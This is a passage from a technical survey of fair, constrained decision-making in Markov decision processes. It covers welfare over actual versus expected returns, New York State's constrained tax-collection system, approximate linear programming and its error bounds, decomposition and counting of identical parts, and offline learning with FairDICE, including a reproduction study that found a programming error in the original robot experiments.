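Adding totals to the state makes the model much larger, though recording full histories would enlarge it far more. In the task example, seven tasks allow 3⁷ = 2,187 histories but only 36 pairs of totals. In most models, however, the planner has to round the totals. With 100 levels per stakeholder, each original state becomes 10,000 states for two stakeholders and ten billion for five. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) rounds a single total cost in this way and then solves a series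 of linear programs.

Reformulating the problem is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general, because even approximately maximizing the expected Nash welfare of actual totals is computationally intractable, as Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. For example, suppose n stakeholders live at different places on a road map, each earns 1 for a visit, and a delivery vehicle has time for exactly n visits. The product of the actual returns is positive only if one route reaches everybody, and finding out whether a map has such a route is known to be computationally hard. The product of the expected returns is easier to maximize, because different stakeholders can get their visits in different runs.

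Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that the controller also has to keep measuring rewards after it goes into service. In their example, chance first gives 4 to one of two objectives, and the controller then chooses which one receives another 4. If it can observe which objective received the first 4, it can always give the second to the other, so the smaller total is 4 in every run. If it cannot, it chooses wrongly half the time, and the average smaller total falls to 2. A safe alternative that gives 3 to each objective is then better. A bus operator who cannot measure waiting times might likewise do better with a plan that does not depend on them.

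Hall and colleagues also question whether the record should last forever. An allocation from ten years ago probably should not affect how buses are shared today, so they suggest gradually reducing the weight of old rewards or counting only those from a recent period.

### A good average can hide poor runs

For a concave welfare function, the welfare of the average returns is at least as high as the average welfare of the actual returns, and the difference can be large. Under the max-min policy for the two-district vehicle, both stakeholders have an expected return of 0.474, but the smaller of the two actual returns averages only 0.22 because in many runs the vehicle leaves A very early or very late. The six-step clock policy from the otter case gives the worse-off stakeholder 0.469 in every run.

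*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem with other objectives. In one test, a controller had to divide six steps as evenly as possible among three states. The policy that was best on average over infinitely many runs chose randomly in all three states, so some runs were uneven. The best policy for a single run remembered where it had been and divided the time equally in every run. The paper also proves that the possible loss from using a policy optimized for infinitely many runs shrinks as one over the square root of the number of runs used to judge it, so it is greatest when there is only one run.

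They suggested that the difference fades if a run is infinitely long. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that it does not fade with discounting, because the early steps keep their weight however long the run lasts. For long-run averages, it does fade if every policy settles into a single long-run pattern, because luck then evens out within each run.

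Mutti and colleagues computed their single-run policies by adding the whole history to the state, which makes the model grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) avoids listing all the histories by searching a tree of possible futures before each action, starting from what has happened so far. With enough search, this method finds the best action. It can handle objectives such as minimizing the largest of several costs, which is max-min welfare expressed in costs.

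### Equal chances or equal results

People often accept unequal results when everyone had an equal chance. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) gives the example of randomized experiments, in which everyone has the same chance of each treatment but receives different ones. Judging policies by expected cost also respects what everyone wants beforehand. Suppose two agents have one task to cover. With a coin flip each expects a cost of 5, and with a split each bears 8, so both would choose the coin flip if they care about expected cost. A planner who minimizes the largest actual cost would overrule them, because the coin flip always leaves one agent with a cost of 10.

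The case for judging actual outcomes is that once the coin lands, one agent faces a cost of 10 and the other faces none, and the fairness of the toss does not reduce that cost. A planner who looked only at expectations from this point on would want to toss again, and again after each toss. *Assessing risky social situations* discusses this objection. The actual-total rule avoids the problem because, once the state includes past rewards, the rest of an optimal plan remains optimal.

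No approach keeps all the advantages of both views. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that if a planner ranks gambles by expected value and always respects unanimous preferences, the welfare function must be a weighted sum. According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, those who want more priority for the worst-off have since hesitated between judging expectations, which gives up ranking by expected value, and judging results, which gives up always respecting unanimous preferences.

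*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes a partial remedy. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the return that would be just as good if everyone received it, then averages these returns, weighting each by the probability of its outcome. If everyone gets the same return as everyone else in every outcome, this rule agrees with what they all prefer.

The proposal matters for Nash welfare, where the equal return is the geometric mean. Suppose two stakeholders can each have 1 for certain, or take a gamble in which both get 0.2 or both get 2 with equal probability. The gamble gives each of them 1.1 on average and creates no inequality. A planner who maximizes the average geometric mean takes the gamble, but one who maximizes the average sum of logarithms does not. The two forms of Nash welfare lead to the same choice when the planner applies them to expected returns,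 but using the logarithm on actual returns makes the planner more averse to risk, even though the stakeholders may not be.

Judging fairness by average outcomes seems reasonable for the buses if the same travellers use them for years and the good and bad weeks even out. Actual outcomes matter more when there is no second chance, and *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) recommends using them in emergencies such as disaster response. In its tests, at about 95% efficiency, optimizing for either measure of fairness improved that measure by only 3% to 5% compared with optimizing for the other.

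Planners can often improve actual results without changing the expected ones. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) describes work on dividing goods that combines exact guarantees about expectations with weaker guarantees about every result. In the two-task example, the single coin flip for who goes first gives both agents the same expected costs as separate flips and never leaves one of them with both tasks. In larger problems, a planner can solve the program with past rewards included in the state and a minimum set for each stakeholder's expected return, which is still a linear constraint.

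## New York tax collection: models too large to enumerate

Many models are too large to solve even without past rewards in the state. The program over occupancy measures has one variable for each state-action pair, and every new part of the system multiplies the number of states. The earlier model of five warehouses has 3⁵ = 243 states and six actions, so its program has 1,458 variables. Twenty warehouses have 3²⁰ joint states, about 3.5 billion. With 21 actions, the program has about 73 billion variables, and storing one solution would take almost 600 gigabytes.

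New York State's tax department worked with IBM to develop a system for planning the collection of overdue taxes from more than a million debtors. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville et al., 2010) describes the system. Each debtor is described by about 200 features, such as the tax paid last year and the number of days since the last warrant. Even if every feature had only two possible values, one debtor could be in 2²⁰⁰ different states, a 61-digit number that is too large to enumerate.

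### Allocating a day's work

The system chooses among 11 actions for each debtor, including a letter, a phone call, a field visit, a transfer to another office and no action. The two most serious are a warrant, which is a lien on the debtor's assets, and a levy, which requires a bank or other third party to hand over the debtor's money. The law allows a levy only after a warrant, so part of a warrant's value is that it permits a levy later. About 300 legal and business rules rule out certain actions for certain debtors.

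Each office also has limited staff hours. In the published example, the call centre has 225 hours a day, enough for about 1,600 phone calls or 2,500 levies. A standard constrained MDP would limit the discounted total of hours over time, but an office cannot save today's unused hours for next year, so Abe and colleagues apply the limits at every step.

The system groups similar debtors into segments. From about a million past records it estimates R(g,a), the long-run value of taking action a on a debtor in segment g. If M(g,a) is the number of debtors in the segment who receive that action, which takes h(a) hours, the program is

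maximize Σ_{g,a} R(g,a) · M(g,a)

subject to Σ_{g,a} h(a) · M(g,a) ≤ the hours available, Σ_a M(g,a) = the size of segment g, and M(g,a) ≥ 0,

with a separate limit on hours for each office. After solving it, the system estimates R again on the assumption that later decisions will follow the new allocation, and repeats the two steps several times.

Dividing M(g,a) by the size of segment g gives a policy, just as normalizing an occupancy measure in each state does. In one segment of debtors without a warrant, the system assigned warrants to 5,103 and no action to 152. In another, it moved 201 debtors to a district office and took no action on 1,424. Debtors with similar records can therefore get different treatment, as could miles of poor road in Arizona.

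This program has no flow constraints. Instead, Abe and colleagues assume that the overall mix of debtors stays about the same whatever the collectors do. If that is wrong, the estimates of long-run value will be inaccurate, but the staff limits will still hold, because the system allocates actions every week to the debtors actually due for a decision.

### Revenue after the first year

The system went into service in December 2009. In *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012) report that collections were $83m (8.2%) higher in 2010 than in 2009. Collections had normally grown by 2% to 4% a year, so they credit the system with $40m to $50m of the increase. The department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22% and revenue per levy by 11%. The department had spent about $4m on the project, and IBM had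 spent about $5m on the underlying research.

These figures come from the department and IBM, and they compare one year with the next without a control group. A new scheme for matching bank accounts to tax debts had already made 2009 an unusually good year, and the department was short of staff for much of 2010, so it had expected growth of only 3%. That makes the result more impressive, but the growth could still have had other causes. Keeping some randomly chosen debtors under the old rules would have isolated the system's effect.

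Debtors benefited from the fall in warrants and levies, but no constraint required it. The reward was mostly the money collected, and the fall happened because the system put staff time to better use. To guarantee fewer levies, the department could lower the cap on their number, a linear constraint already in the program.

### Approximate linear programming

Approximate linear programming stays closer to the original program and comes with error bounds. Paul Schweitzer and Abraham Seidmann proposed it in 1985. It starts from the dual program, which has one unknown V(s) per state, and restricts V to a weighted sum of a few chosen features:

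V(s) = c₁φ₁(s) + c₂φ₂(s) + … + c_mφ_m(s).

For the warehouses, one feature might be the number of risky sites. The unknowns are now the m weights c_k instead of billions of values V(s).

De Farias and Van Roy, in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, bound the error of the result. Let V* be the true optimal value and ε the largest error, over all states, of the best possible choice of weights. If the features include a constant, the program's solution V satisfies

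average of |V − V*| ≤ 2ε/(1−γ),

where the average uses the weights that the objective places on the states.

To see why, let V̂ be the combination within ε of V* everywhere. It may violate the dual constraints, which require V(s) to be at least the immediate reward plus γ times the expected next value. Replacing V* with V̂ can lower the left side by ε and raise the right side by γε, so the violation is at most (1+γ)ε. Adding a constant k to V̂ raises the left side by k but the right side only by γk. A constant of (1+γ)ε/(1−γ) therefore repairs every constraint, and the repaired function is within

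ε + (1+γ)ε/(1−γ) = 2ε/(1−γ)

of V*. Every V that satisfies the constraints is at least V* in every state, and the program picks the one with the lowest average, so its average error can't be larger than that of the repaired function.

The factor is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99. De Farias and Van Roy call this bound very loose and derive a tighter one for features suited to the problem. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012) write in *Approximate Dynamic Programming* that guarantees of this kind were the first for any approximate dynamic programming method. They also question whether V should have to stay on one side of V* in every state, since dropping that requirement might improve the fit.

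Any positive weights on the states lead to the same V in the exact program, but in the approximate program the weights determine which states get an accurate value. De Farias and Van Roy prove that if a controller always takes the action that looks best according to V, its loss is at most 1/(1−γ) times the average error of V over the states it visits, weighted by its own occupancy measure. The best weights therefore depend on a policy that the planner does not yet have. One remedy is to solve the program several times, each time with weights based on the previous policy. In *Self-guided Approximate Linear Programs*, Pakiman (2020) generates features at random instead of designing them, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of their number, but warns that badly chosen weights can still lead to poor policies.

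The program still has one constraint for each state-action pair, 73 billion for the twenty warehouses. A planner can impose only a random sample of them. De Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, show that a sample of

(4/η) · (m ln(12/η) + ln(2/δ))

constraints is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that any V satisfying the sample violates at most a share η of all the constraints. With 60 features and both η and δ at 1%, that is about 172,000 constraints. The total number of constraints does not appear in the formula, because m unknowns leave little room for constraints that are very different from all those in the sample.

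However, the share η weights each constraint by its probability of being sampled, so a few violated constraints can still ruin a solution if important states are rarely sampled. The bound on the error of V therefore assumes an ideal sampling distribution, which depends on the optimal policy. De Farias and Van Roy describe this as a major weakness. The certificate from the first section is also lost, because a V that violates some constraints may not be an upper bound on what every policy can achieve.

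### Limits that hold only on paper

Restricting V has a less obvious effect on the occupancy measure. Each unknown in the dual corresponds to one constraint on x. With one V(s) per state, there is one flow constraint per state. With m weights there are only m constraints:

Σ_s φ_k(s) · [Σ_a x(s,a) − (1−γ)μ(s) − γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) · x(s′,a′)] = 0, for each feature k.

The bracketed term is the imbalance at state s, the amount by which the occupancy of s differs from what flows into it. The exact program requires every imbalance to be zero, while the approximate one only requires their weighted sum to be zero for each feature. True occupancy measures satisfy these equations, but so do many vectors that no policy can produce.

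If the only feature for the two-district vehicle is a constant, the only remaining equation is that the shares add up to 1. Maximizing J1 subject to J2 ≥ 0.3 then gives x(A,stay) = 0.7 and x(B,stay) = 0.3. This appears to beat the true optimum, J1 = 2/3, because the solution places the vehicle in B without driving it there. As with the long-run averages in the first section, converting the solution to a policy by division gives "always stay", and stakeholder 2 gets nothing. Raising the minimum for J2 doesn't help, since any value between 0 and 1 leads to the same policy. Adding a second feature that distinguishes A from B restores the exact program.

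More detailed features can fail in the same way. Suppose that each of the twenty warehouses is risky 5% of the time, that an inspection makes a risky warehouse normal again, and that the 60 features record only each warehouse's condition. The flow then has to balance for each warehouse separately, but not for combinations of them. A solution can put all its time on states in which exactly one warehouse is risky and the inspector is there, so no incident ever happens. But if the warehouses became risky independently, two or more would be risky at once 26% of the time. The solution could therefore meet a stakeholder's limit on incidents even though the policy could exceed that limit in use.

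The solution may not specify a policy. A corner solution of this program has at most as many non-zero variables as constraints. With 60 features and 20 limits, at most 80 of the 73 billion variables are non-zero, so the division formula divides by zero in nearly every state. Planners can instead use V to choose actions, with each limited reward added to the objective and weighted by its multiplier. But the multipliers can leave several actions tied in the states where the policy needs to randomize to meet a limit, as the language-model case showed.

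Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Symmetric Approximate Linear Programming for Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained Problems*, looked for an approximation better suited to limits. If x were written as a combination of a few features and satisfied all the flow constraints, it would belong to a real policy and its limits would hold, but they found that some of the necessary calculations cannot be done efficiently. They therefore approximate V and x together, which makes the program manageable but again leaves flow balanced only approximately.

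Planners can test the policy from any approximation in a simulator before promising anything to stakeholders. If each run's return is between 0 and 1, 10,000 runs estimate every stakeholder's expected return with a standard error of at most 0.005. This test shows whether the policy meets a limit in the model, but not how to repair the policy if it doesn't.

### Splitting a model into parts

Many large models consist of small ones that interact only through a shared resource. The warehouses share an inspector, and New York's debtors compete for staff hours. Researchers call such a model a weakly coupled MDP.

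If the resource limit has to hold only on average, the model splits into parts, each with its own small occupancy measure and flow constraints, and a single inequality limits their total use of the resource. With three conditions and two actions per warehouse, inspect or not, the twenty warehouses need 120 variables instead of 73 billion. Any policy that meets the limit at every step also meets it on average, so the program gives an upper bound on the best objective value. Under its solution, two warehouses can be due for inspection at once, and the controller then needs a rule for choosing between them.

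How much this matters depends on the number of parts. If each warehouse independently needs an inspection 5% of the time, demand averages one visit per step with a standard deviation of about one, so the inspector is often overloaded. With a million debtors who each independently need an action 5% of the time, demand averages 50,000 with a standard deviation of about 220, which is less than half a percent of the average. A small reserve of staff would then almost always be enough, though an economic shock that affected many debtors at once would require a larger one.

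The split also requires each part to be small enough to enumerate. The model of a single debtor with 200 features is too large for that, so New York needed segments and estimated values as well.

### Counting identical parts

Planners can shrink a model with identical parts and still solve it exactly. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) study generalized Gini welfare for machines that wear out and share a limited supply of replacements. They prove that if the machines follow the same model, use resources in the same way and start from a distribution that favours none of them, some policy that maximizes the sum of returns is also the fairest by this measure.

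The proof starts from any policy, relabels the machines in every possible order, and averages the resulting occupancy measures. The average is still in the occupancy polytope, so a single policy produces it. Under that policy, every machine gets the same return, equal to the machines' average return under the original policy. The sum of returns is therefore unchanged, and Gini welfare cannot fall, because it is concave and does not depend on how the machines are labeled. The same argument applies to max-min and Nash welfare.

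When warehouses are identical, the state can record how many are in each condition instead of which ones. Twenty identical warehouses with three possible conditions each then have only 231 states instead of 3.5 billion. With two types of warehouse, ten of each, counting each type separately would give 66² = 4,356 states. The saving disappears if every warehouse is different.

Tu and colleagues timed both versions on seven machines, each with three conditions, with one replacement allowed per step. The full Gini program had 17,510 variables and took 864 seconds. The version with counts had 144 variables and took 205 seconds, but the solver ran for less than one second. Almost all the rest was spent preparing the data, including the transition probabilities, so a small program can still be slow if building it means going through the large model.

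They also trained neural networks that take the share of machines in each condition as input and so work for any number of machines. For small cases, the exact program gave the optimum for comparison. With five machines and steeply rising running costs, the best possible Gini welfare was 13.77. A network trained for five machines reached 12.96, and one trained on two to five machines reached 13.28. The Whittle index, a standard rule that gives each machine a priority based on its own small model, reached 12.47. With a second set of costs, all three methods were within 0.05 of the optimum, 15.91. For 10 to 100 machines, the networks again did better than the Whittle index, but how far they fell short of the optimum is unknown because no exact solution was available.

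### Faster solvers

A better algorithm can help even when a model has no parts to separate or count. Grontas and colleagues use operator splitting, which handles the flow constraints and the stakeholders' limits separately. One step solves an MDP without the limits, but with a penalty for moving far from the current point. The next step moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the limits, ignoring the flow constraints. The method tracks the gap between the two results and uses it to correct the next round, repeating both steps until the results agree.

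The first step solves a large system of linear equations whose matrix is the same in every round, so the computer has to factorize it only once. With ten linear limits, the second step reduces to a problem with ten unknowns.

Grontas and colleagues tested operator splitting on random models with up to 5,000 states and 10 actions, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory. In the hardest linear test, each action could lead to half the states, giving 125 million non-zero transition probabilities. Operator splitting took 11 seconds, a method that adjusts multipliers took 86, and the commercial solver Gurobi took 757. When each action could lead to only 5% of the states, Gurobi's time fell to 72 seconds. Gurobi was the fastest with 100 states. When the problem included a curved limit on the distance from an expert's occupancy measure, Gurobi ran out of memory at 3,000 states in the denser models, while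 operator splitting took 10 seconds at 5,000.

Operator splitting was less accurate than Gurobi, with objective values typically 1% to 5% worse. But unlike the error from a poor choice of features, this error shrinks if the method runs longer, and a planner can measure how far the current answer is from satisfying the flow constraints and the limits.

| Program | States | Variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
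| Gini welfare, seven machines, full model | 2,187 | 17,510 | 864 s |
| The same machines, counted by condition | 36 | 144 | 205 s |
| Ten linear limits, Gurobi | 5,000 | 50,000 | 757 s |
| The same limits, operator splitting | 5,000 | 50,000 | 11 s |

In these tests, published since late 2024, the exact and near-exact programs had thousands of states and tens of thousands of variables. Larger programs are possible, since the researchers used ordinary computers and the largest models had unusually dense transitions. A model in which each action leads to only a few states, as with road repairs, could be considerably larger. But the program for twenty different warehouses would have more than a million times as many variables as the largest program in the table.

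## Learning from recorded data: welfare without a known model

A hospital that wants a treatment policy to be fair to several groups of patients may have only records of past treatments, with no reliable transition probabilities and no permission to experiment. *FairDICE* describes how to learn a welfare-maximizing policy from such records without trying out any policies during learning. It builds on research that also used experience in place of a known model, but usually let the controller explore.

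### Convex reinforcement learning as a game

Convex reinforcement learning means maximizing a concave function of the occupancy measure when the transition probabilities are unknown. Before it was applied to fairness, Elad Hazan and colleagues used it for exploration in 2019, with a controller that maximizes the entropy of its state occupancies, which is highest when it spends equal time in every state. In 2020 Junyu Zhang and colleagues extended policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, to general concave functions. In 2021 Tom Zahavy and colleagues described the problem as a game. In Milosevic and Scherf's summary, a policy player tries to maximize a payoff and a reward player chooses reward functions to minimize it.

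For Nash welfare, the game follows from a fact about logarithms. The logarithm lies below all its tangents, so ln J is the smallest value of λJ − ln λ − 1 over all λ > 0, which it reaches at λ = 1/J. Maximizing Nash welfare with zero fallbacks therefore means finding

the maximum over policies of the minimum over weights λ of Σ_i (λ_i J_i − ln λ_i − 1).

When the weights are fixed, the policy player has an ordinary MDP to solve, as in the max-min game from the otter case. The Frank–Wolfe method from the consensus-statement case uses the same game, but moves only part of the way towards each best response.

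### What hidden convexity guarantees

The problem is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the policy, a property known as hidden convexity. Every locally optimal policy is still globally optimal if the policy is a table whose action probabilities can be chosen freely in each state, and if every policy visits every state. Suppose a policy has occupancy measure x and a better one has y. Moving x slightly towards y improves a concave objective, and the division formula turns the new occupancy measure into a policy close to the original. The original policy was therefore not locally optimal.

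A neural network may be unable to make that small change, because adjusting its behaviour in one state also alters its behaviour in others. Consider a tiny network for the two-district vehicle that ignores the current district and chooses A as the next location with probability p. The returns are J1 = p(0.1 + 0.9p) and J2 = 0.9(1 − p)², and their sum is

1.8p² − 1.7p + 0.9.

The sum is 0.9 at p = 0, falls to 0.5 near p = 0.47 and rises to 1 at p = 1. If training starts at p = 0.4 and follows the slope, it ends at p = 0 and misses the better policy at p = 1. A table would not get stuck there, because it could raise the probability of staying in A without also making the vehicle leave B.

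Milosevic and Scherf argue that a nonlinear objective does not make this difficulty fundamentally worse, because deep reinforcement learning is already limited to local optima when the objective is an ordinary reward. Near the current policy, any differentiable objective behaves like a fixed reward equal to its slope. Methods such as PPO, which take small steps from the current policy, can use that reward and recompute it after each step. Q-learning would need changes, because it computes the best policy under a fixed reward, which for the vehicle would again be "remain" or "relocate".

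### A bound for controllers that can explore

Stronger guarantees need assumptions about the model. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′),

where φ and ψ are known lists of features and M is an unknown matrix. The controller then has to learn only M, however many states there are. After each batch of runs it estimates M and its own occupancy measure, and uses the slope of the objective as a reward. It adds a bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain, then updates the policy.

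With d features in φ and d′ in ψ, this method comes within ε of the best value after about

H⁸ · d(d² + d′) · (L + G)⁴ / ε⁴

runs of H steps each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. G limits how steep the objective can be, and L limits how quickly its slope can change. A version that reuses old runs needs a number proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many runs instead of sixteen. It has an additional error that depends on the family of policies it uses. Lin and colleagues extend the 1/ε² result to models in which only φ is known.

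The theorems do not cover the Nash program. They require an objective that is a sum of separate functions for each step, and the slope for a state-action pair may depend only on the occupancy of that pair or of a limited number of other pairs. Imitating an expert and maximizing a smoothed entropy both qualify, but the slope of Nash welfare, Σ_i r_i(s,a)/J_i, depends on each stakeholder's return over the whole run. This may be a limitation of the proof more than of the approach, since the slope requires only one extra number per stakeholder. The theorems also exclude max-min welfare, because its slope jumps when a different stakeholder becomes the worst-off.

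### Occupancy ratios

A controller that cannot explore has to judge new policies from old behaviour. Let d_D(s,a) be the share of recorded steps on which the system was in state s and took action a. *FairDICE* writes the unknown occupancy measure as

x(s,a) = w(s,a) · d_D(s,a),

where w is the occupancy ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the new policy should spend twice as much time on a pair as the records do. Each return J_i is then the average of w(s,a)·r_i(s,a) over the records, so estimating it does not require transition probabilities.

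Suppose the records come from a vehicle that chose at random between staying and moving in both districts. Its occupancy measure is (0.275, 0.275, 0.225, 0.225), and that of the Nash policy is (0.5, 0.05, 0.45, 0). The ratios of the second to the first are 1.82, 0.18, 2 and 0, so the recorded steps on which the vehicle stayed get the most weight, trips from A to B get little, and trips back get none.

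Estimates become unreliable when the ratios are far from 1, because a few records then count for a great deal. *FairDICE* therefore subtracts a penalty

β · Σ_{s,a} d_D(s,a) · f(w(s,a)),

where f is strictly convex and zero at w = 1, for example f(w) = ½(w − 1)². A large β keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and a small one lets it pursue welfare more freely.

### The FairDICE program

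Training on small random batches of records biases the estimate of the welfare term, because the expected logarithm of a batch average differs from the logarithm of the true average. *FairDICE* avoids this by introducing a variable k_i for each stakeholder and requiring k_i = J_i. The objective becomes Σ_i u(k_i) minus the penalty, where u is the logarithm for Nash welfare, so the averages over the records appear only in linear constraints.

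Let λ_i be the multiplier of k_i = J_i, and V(s) the multiplier of the flow constraint for state s. Collecting terms gives the Lagrangian

Σ_i (u(k_i) − λ_i k_i) + (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s)V(s) + Σ_{s,a} d_D(s,a) · [w(s,a)e(s,a) − βf(w(s,a))],

where e(s,a) = Σ_i λ_i r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s).

The number e(s,a) measures how much better the action is than the estimate V(s), when λ supplies the weights. For given V and λ, simple formulas give the best w and k. With the quadratic f and Nash welfare they are

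w(s,a) = max(0, 1 + e(s,a)/β) and k_i = 1/λ_i.

Actions that do better than the estimate get ratios above 1, and actions that do much worse get zero. Substituting these formulas leaves a problem in V and λ alone:

minimize (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s)V(s) + Σ_{s,a} d_D(s,a) · [w(s,a)e(s,a) − βf(w(s,a))] − Σ_i (ln λ_i + 1).

The last sum is the reward player's term from the game. The problem is convex if V is stored as a table. With λ fixed, it reduces to OptiDICE, an earlier method for a single reward, so fairness adds only one variable to optimize per stakeholder.

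The transition probabilities still appear in e(s,a). The code uses the next state in each record instead of the average over possible next states. If transitions are random, this causes bias, because the term in brackets is convex in e, so chance variation in e raises its average.

The last step is to recover a policy, which the division formula gives when there are few enough states and actions. For robots with continuous movements, a neural network learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by w(s,a).

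### The weights it learns

At the solution, λ_i = 1/J_i, so the method finds the welfare weights without a search. *FairDICE* illustrates this with one state, two actions and two objectives. The first action gives the objectives rewards of 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3 and 1. The Nash policy takes the first action 58% of the time, for returns of (1.83, 2.75) and weights of 0.545 and 0.364. With these weights fixed, both actions have a weighted reward of exactly 2, so every policy has the same weighted return, as in the language-model case.

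The penalty breaks the tie. If the first action makes up 70% of the recorded actions and β = 1, the best policy takes it 66% of the time, and the weights become 0.596 and 0.335. This policy is also the only one that maximizes the weighted sum with the same penalty.

The change also makes the outcome less fair. The first objective already had the lower return, which falls from 1.83 to 1.68 because the records favour the other objective. The penalty protects against estimation errors, but it also gives weight to past practice.

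### Results on small problems

In the first experiment, an agent starts in one of four connected rooms, and each of the other three contains a goal with its own reward. With probability 0.1, the agent moves in a different direction from the one it chose. The records were 300 runs of a random policy, and β was 0.01. Jain's index, which measures equality, is 1 when the three returns are equal and 1/3 when all of the return comes from one goal.

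| Policy | Sum of log returns | Sum of returns | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy in the records | −16.10 | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Maximizing the sum | −17.33 | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Maximizing Nash welfare | −10.77 | 0.082 | 0.996 |

The Nash policy made the returns almost equal and gave up only about 5% of the total. A second experiment, repeated 1,000 times, used randomly generated MDPs with 50 states. As the theory predicts, a larger α, which moves the objective from the sum toward max-min, gave more equal returns, and a larger β kept policies closer to the records. A very small β reduced performance because the policies relied too heavily on sparse data.

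Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, reproduced these results exactly after obtaining the original code. Their first attempt used a neural network and did much worse. The original experiments used a table for the policy and an exact convex solver, which proved essential.

### An error in the robot experiments

*FairDICE* also reported results on D4MORL, a set of recorded movements of simulated robots. Five tasks have two objectives, such as speed and energy efficiency, and a sixth has three. The researchers compared their method with BC(P), MODT(P) and MORvS(P), three kinds of neural network that imitate the records and take preference weights as input. They tried 30 weightings of each network on each two-objective task. Without searching over weightings, their own method matched or beat the best Nash welfare the others reached, and it seemed to work well across a wide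 range of β.

Adema and colleagues found that a programming error had produced these results. The code should have multiplied each recorded action's log-probability by that action's ratio. Instead, it multiplied every log-probability by every ratio in the batch and added up the products, so every action counted equally. The networks had only imitated the recorded actions, and neither the welfare function nor β affected them. The original researchers confirmed the error.

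With the error fixed, the results depended heavily on β. With most values, the method did worse than plain imitation, and no clear rule predicted a good value, though 0.1 often worked. Even with the best β for each dataset, the method did about as well as imitation on most datasets, but it was clearly better on the expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a running robot.

Plain imitation may have done well because the benchmark is too easy. Adema and colleagues suspect that the recorded policies behaved similarly despite their different preference weights, and that copying their average therefore gave a reasonable compromise. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about problems in which stakeholders want very different things.

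The sensitivity to β is a more serious problem in practice. Adema and colleagues chose the best β by running the trained policies in the simulator. A hospital with only records could not do that, and the reason for learning from records is to avoid such trials.

The corrected method showed some promise on a harder problem, in which a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, with only images as input. Its best Nash welfare score was 4.23, compared with 4.08 for the best policy that maximized the sum. These are averages of only three training runs.

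### When the records leave someone out

Suppose the recorded vehicle never left A. Reweighting its records cannot show what happens in B or how to help stakeholder 2, whose reward is zero in all of them. In the *FairDICE* program, the weight λ₂ then grows without bound, which indicates that stakeholder 2 is badly off, but λ₂ multiplies only zeros and so never changes the policy.

Rare behaviour causes a milder form of the same problem. If the recorded vehicle left A with probability 0.001 at each step and then stayed in B, about 90 of 10,000 records would be from B and about 10 would show the move from A to B. The ratios for these pairs are about 50 under the Nash policy, so stakeholder 2's estimated return would depend heavily on those 10 records.

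Researchers measure coverage by the largest ratio C that a policy needs. When rewards are non-negative, no stakeholder can receive more than C times their average reward in the records. If C is at most 10, stakeholder 2 in this example can receive at most 0.09, compared with 0.45 under the Nash policy. Planners can calculate this limit for each stakeholder before training.

Experiments with biased records show the same weakness. When 80% of the visits in the four-room records went to one goal, the Nash policy was still much fairer than the policy that maximized the sum. But at low β its Jain index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced records. In another test, a simulated government divided benefits among five overlapping groups containing 100 people. Groups that had received more tended to get better options later. The method came close to a fair benchmark policy when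 it learned from random decisions, but failed when it learned from decisions that always favoured one group.

Some methods need less coverage than others. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) study problems with limits on returns. Methods that adjust multipliers usually have to estimate the returns of every policy they try, so the records must cover all of these policies, which for the vehicle would include both "remain" and "relocate". Programs over occupancy ratios sometimes need coverage of only one optimal policy.

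However, good ratios do not guarantee a good policy. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the estimated ratios would give an optimal policy if the planner knew d_D exactly. With a finite sample, weighted imitation still picks a worse policy with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. *FairDICE* uses weighted imitation for its robots. To fix this problem, Ko and colleagues make the policy a variable in the program. Their method needs a number of records proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the optimum and violate the limits by at most ε. They prove this assuming that the planner knows an upper bound on C for an optimal policy, and that the chosen functions can represent that policy's ratios and the action values of every policy.

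None of these methods can replace missing records, so the most direct remedy is to collect better data where experiments are acceptable. Letting the vehicle choose at random for a while would reduce the largest ratio for the Nash policy from about 50 to 2, but each stakeholder would receive only about half of what the Nash policy provides during that time. In larger models, random choices may rarely reach distant states, but a controller that maximizes entropy can be trained to visit them.

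## A maze with hidden position: how partial observation breaks convexity

A robot in a maze may sense the walls around it but not which corridor it is in. If two corridors look the same, it must either act the same way in both or remember how it got there. Müller and Montúfar worked out how requiring the same behaviour in states that look alike changes the program over occupancy measures, using a small maze as one example. The objective and the flow constraints stay linear, but the requirement adds polynomial equations, and the set of possible occupancy measures is then no longer convex.

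### Observations and beliefs

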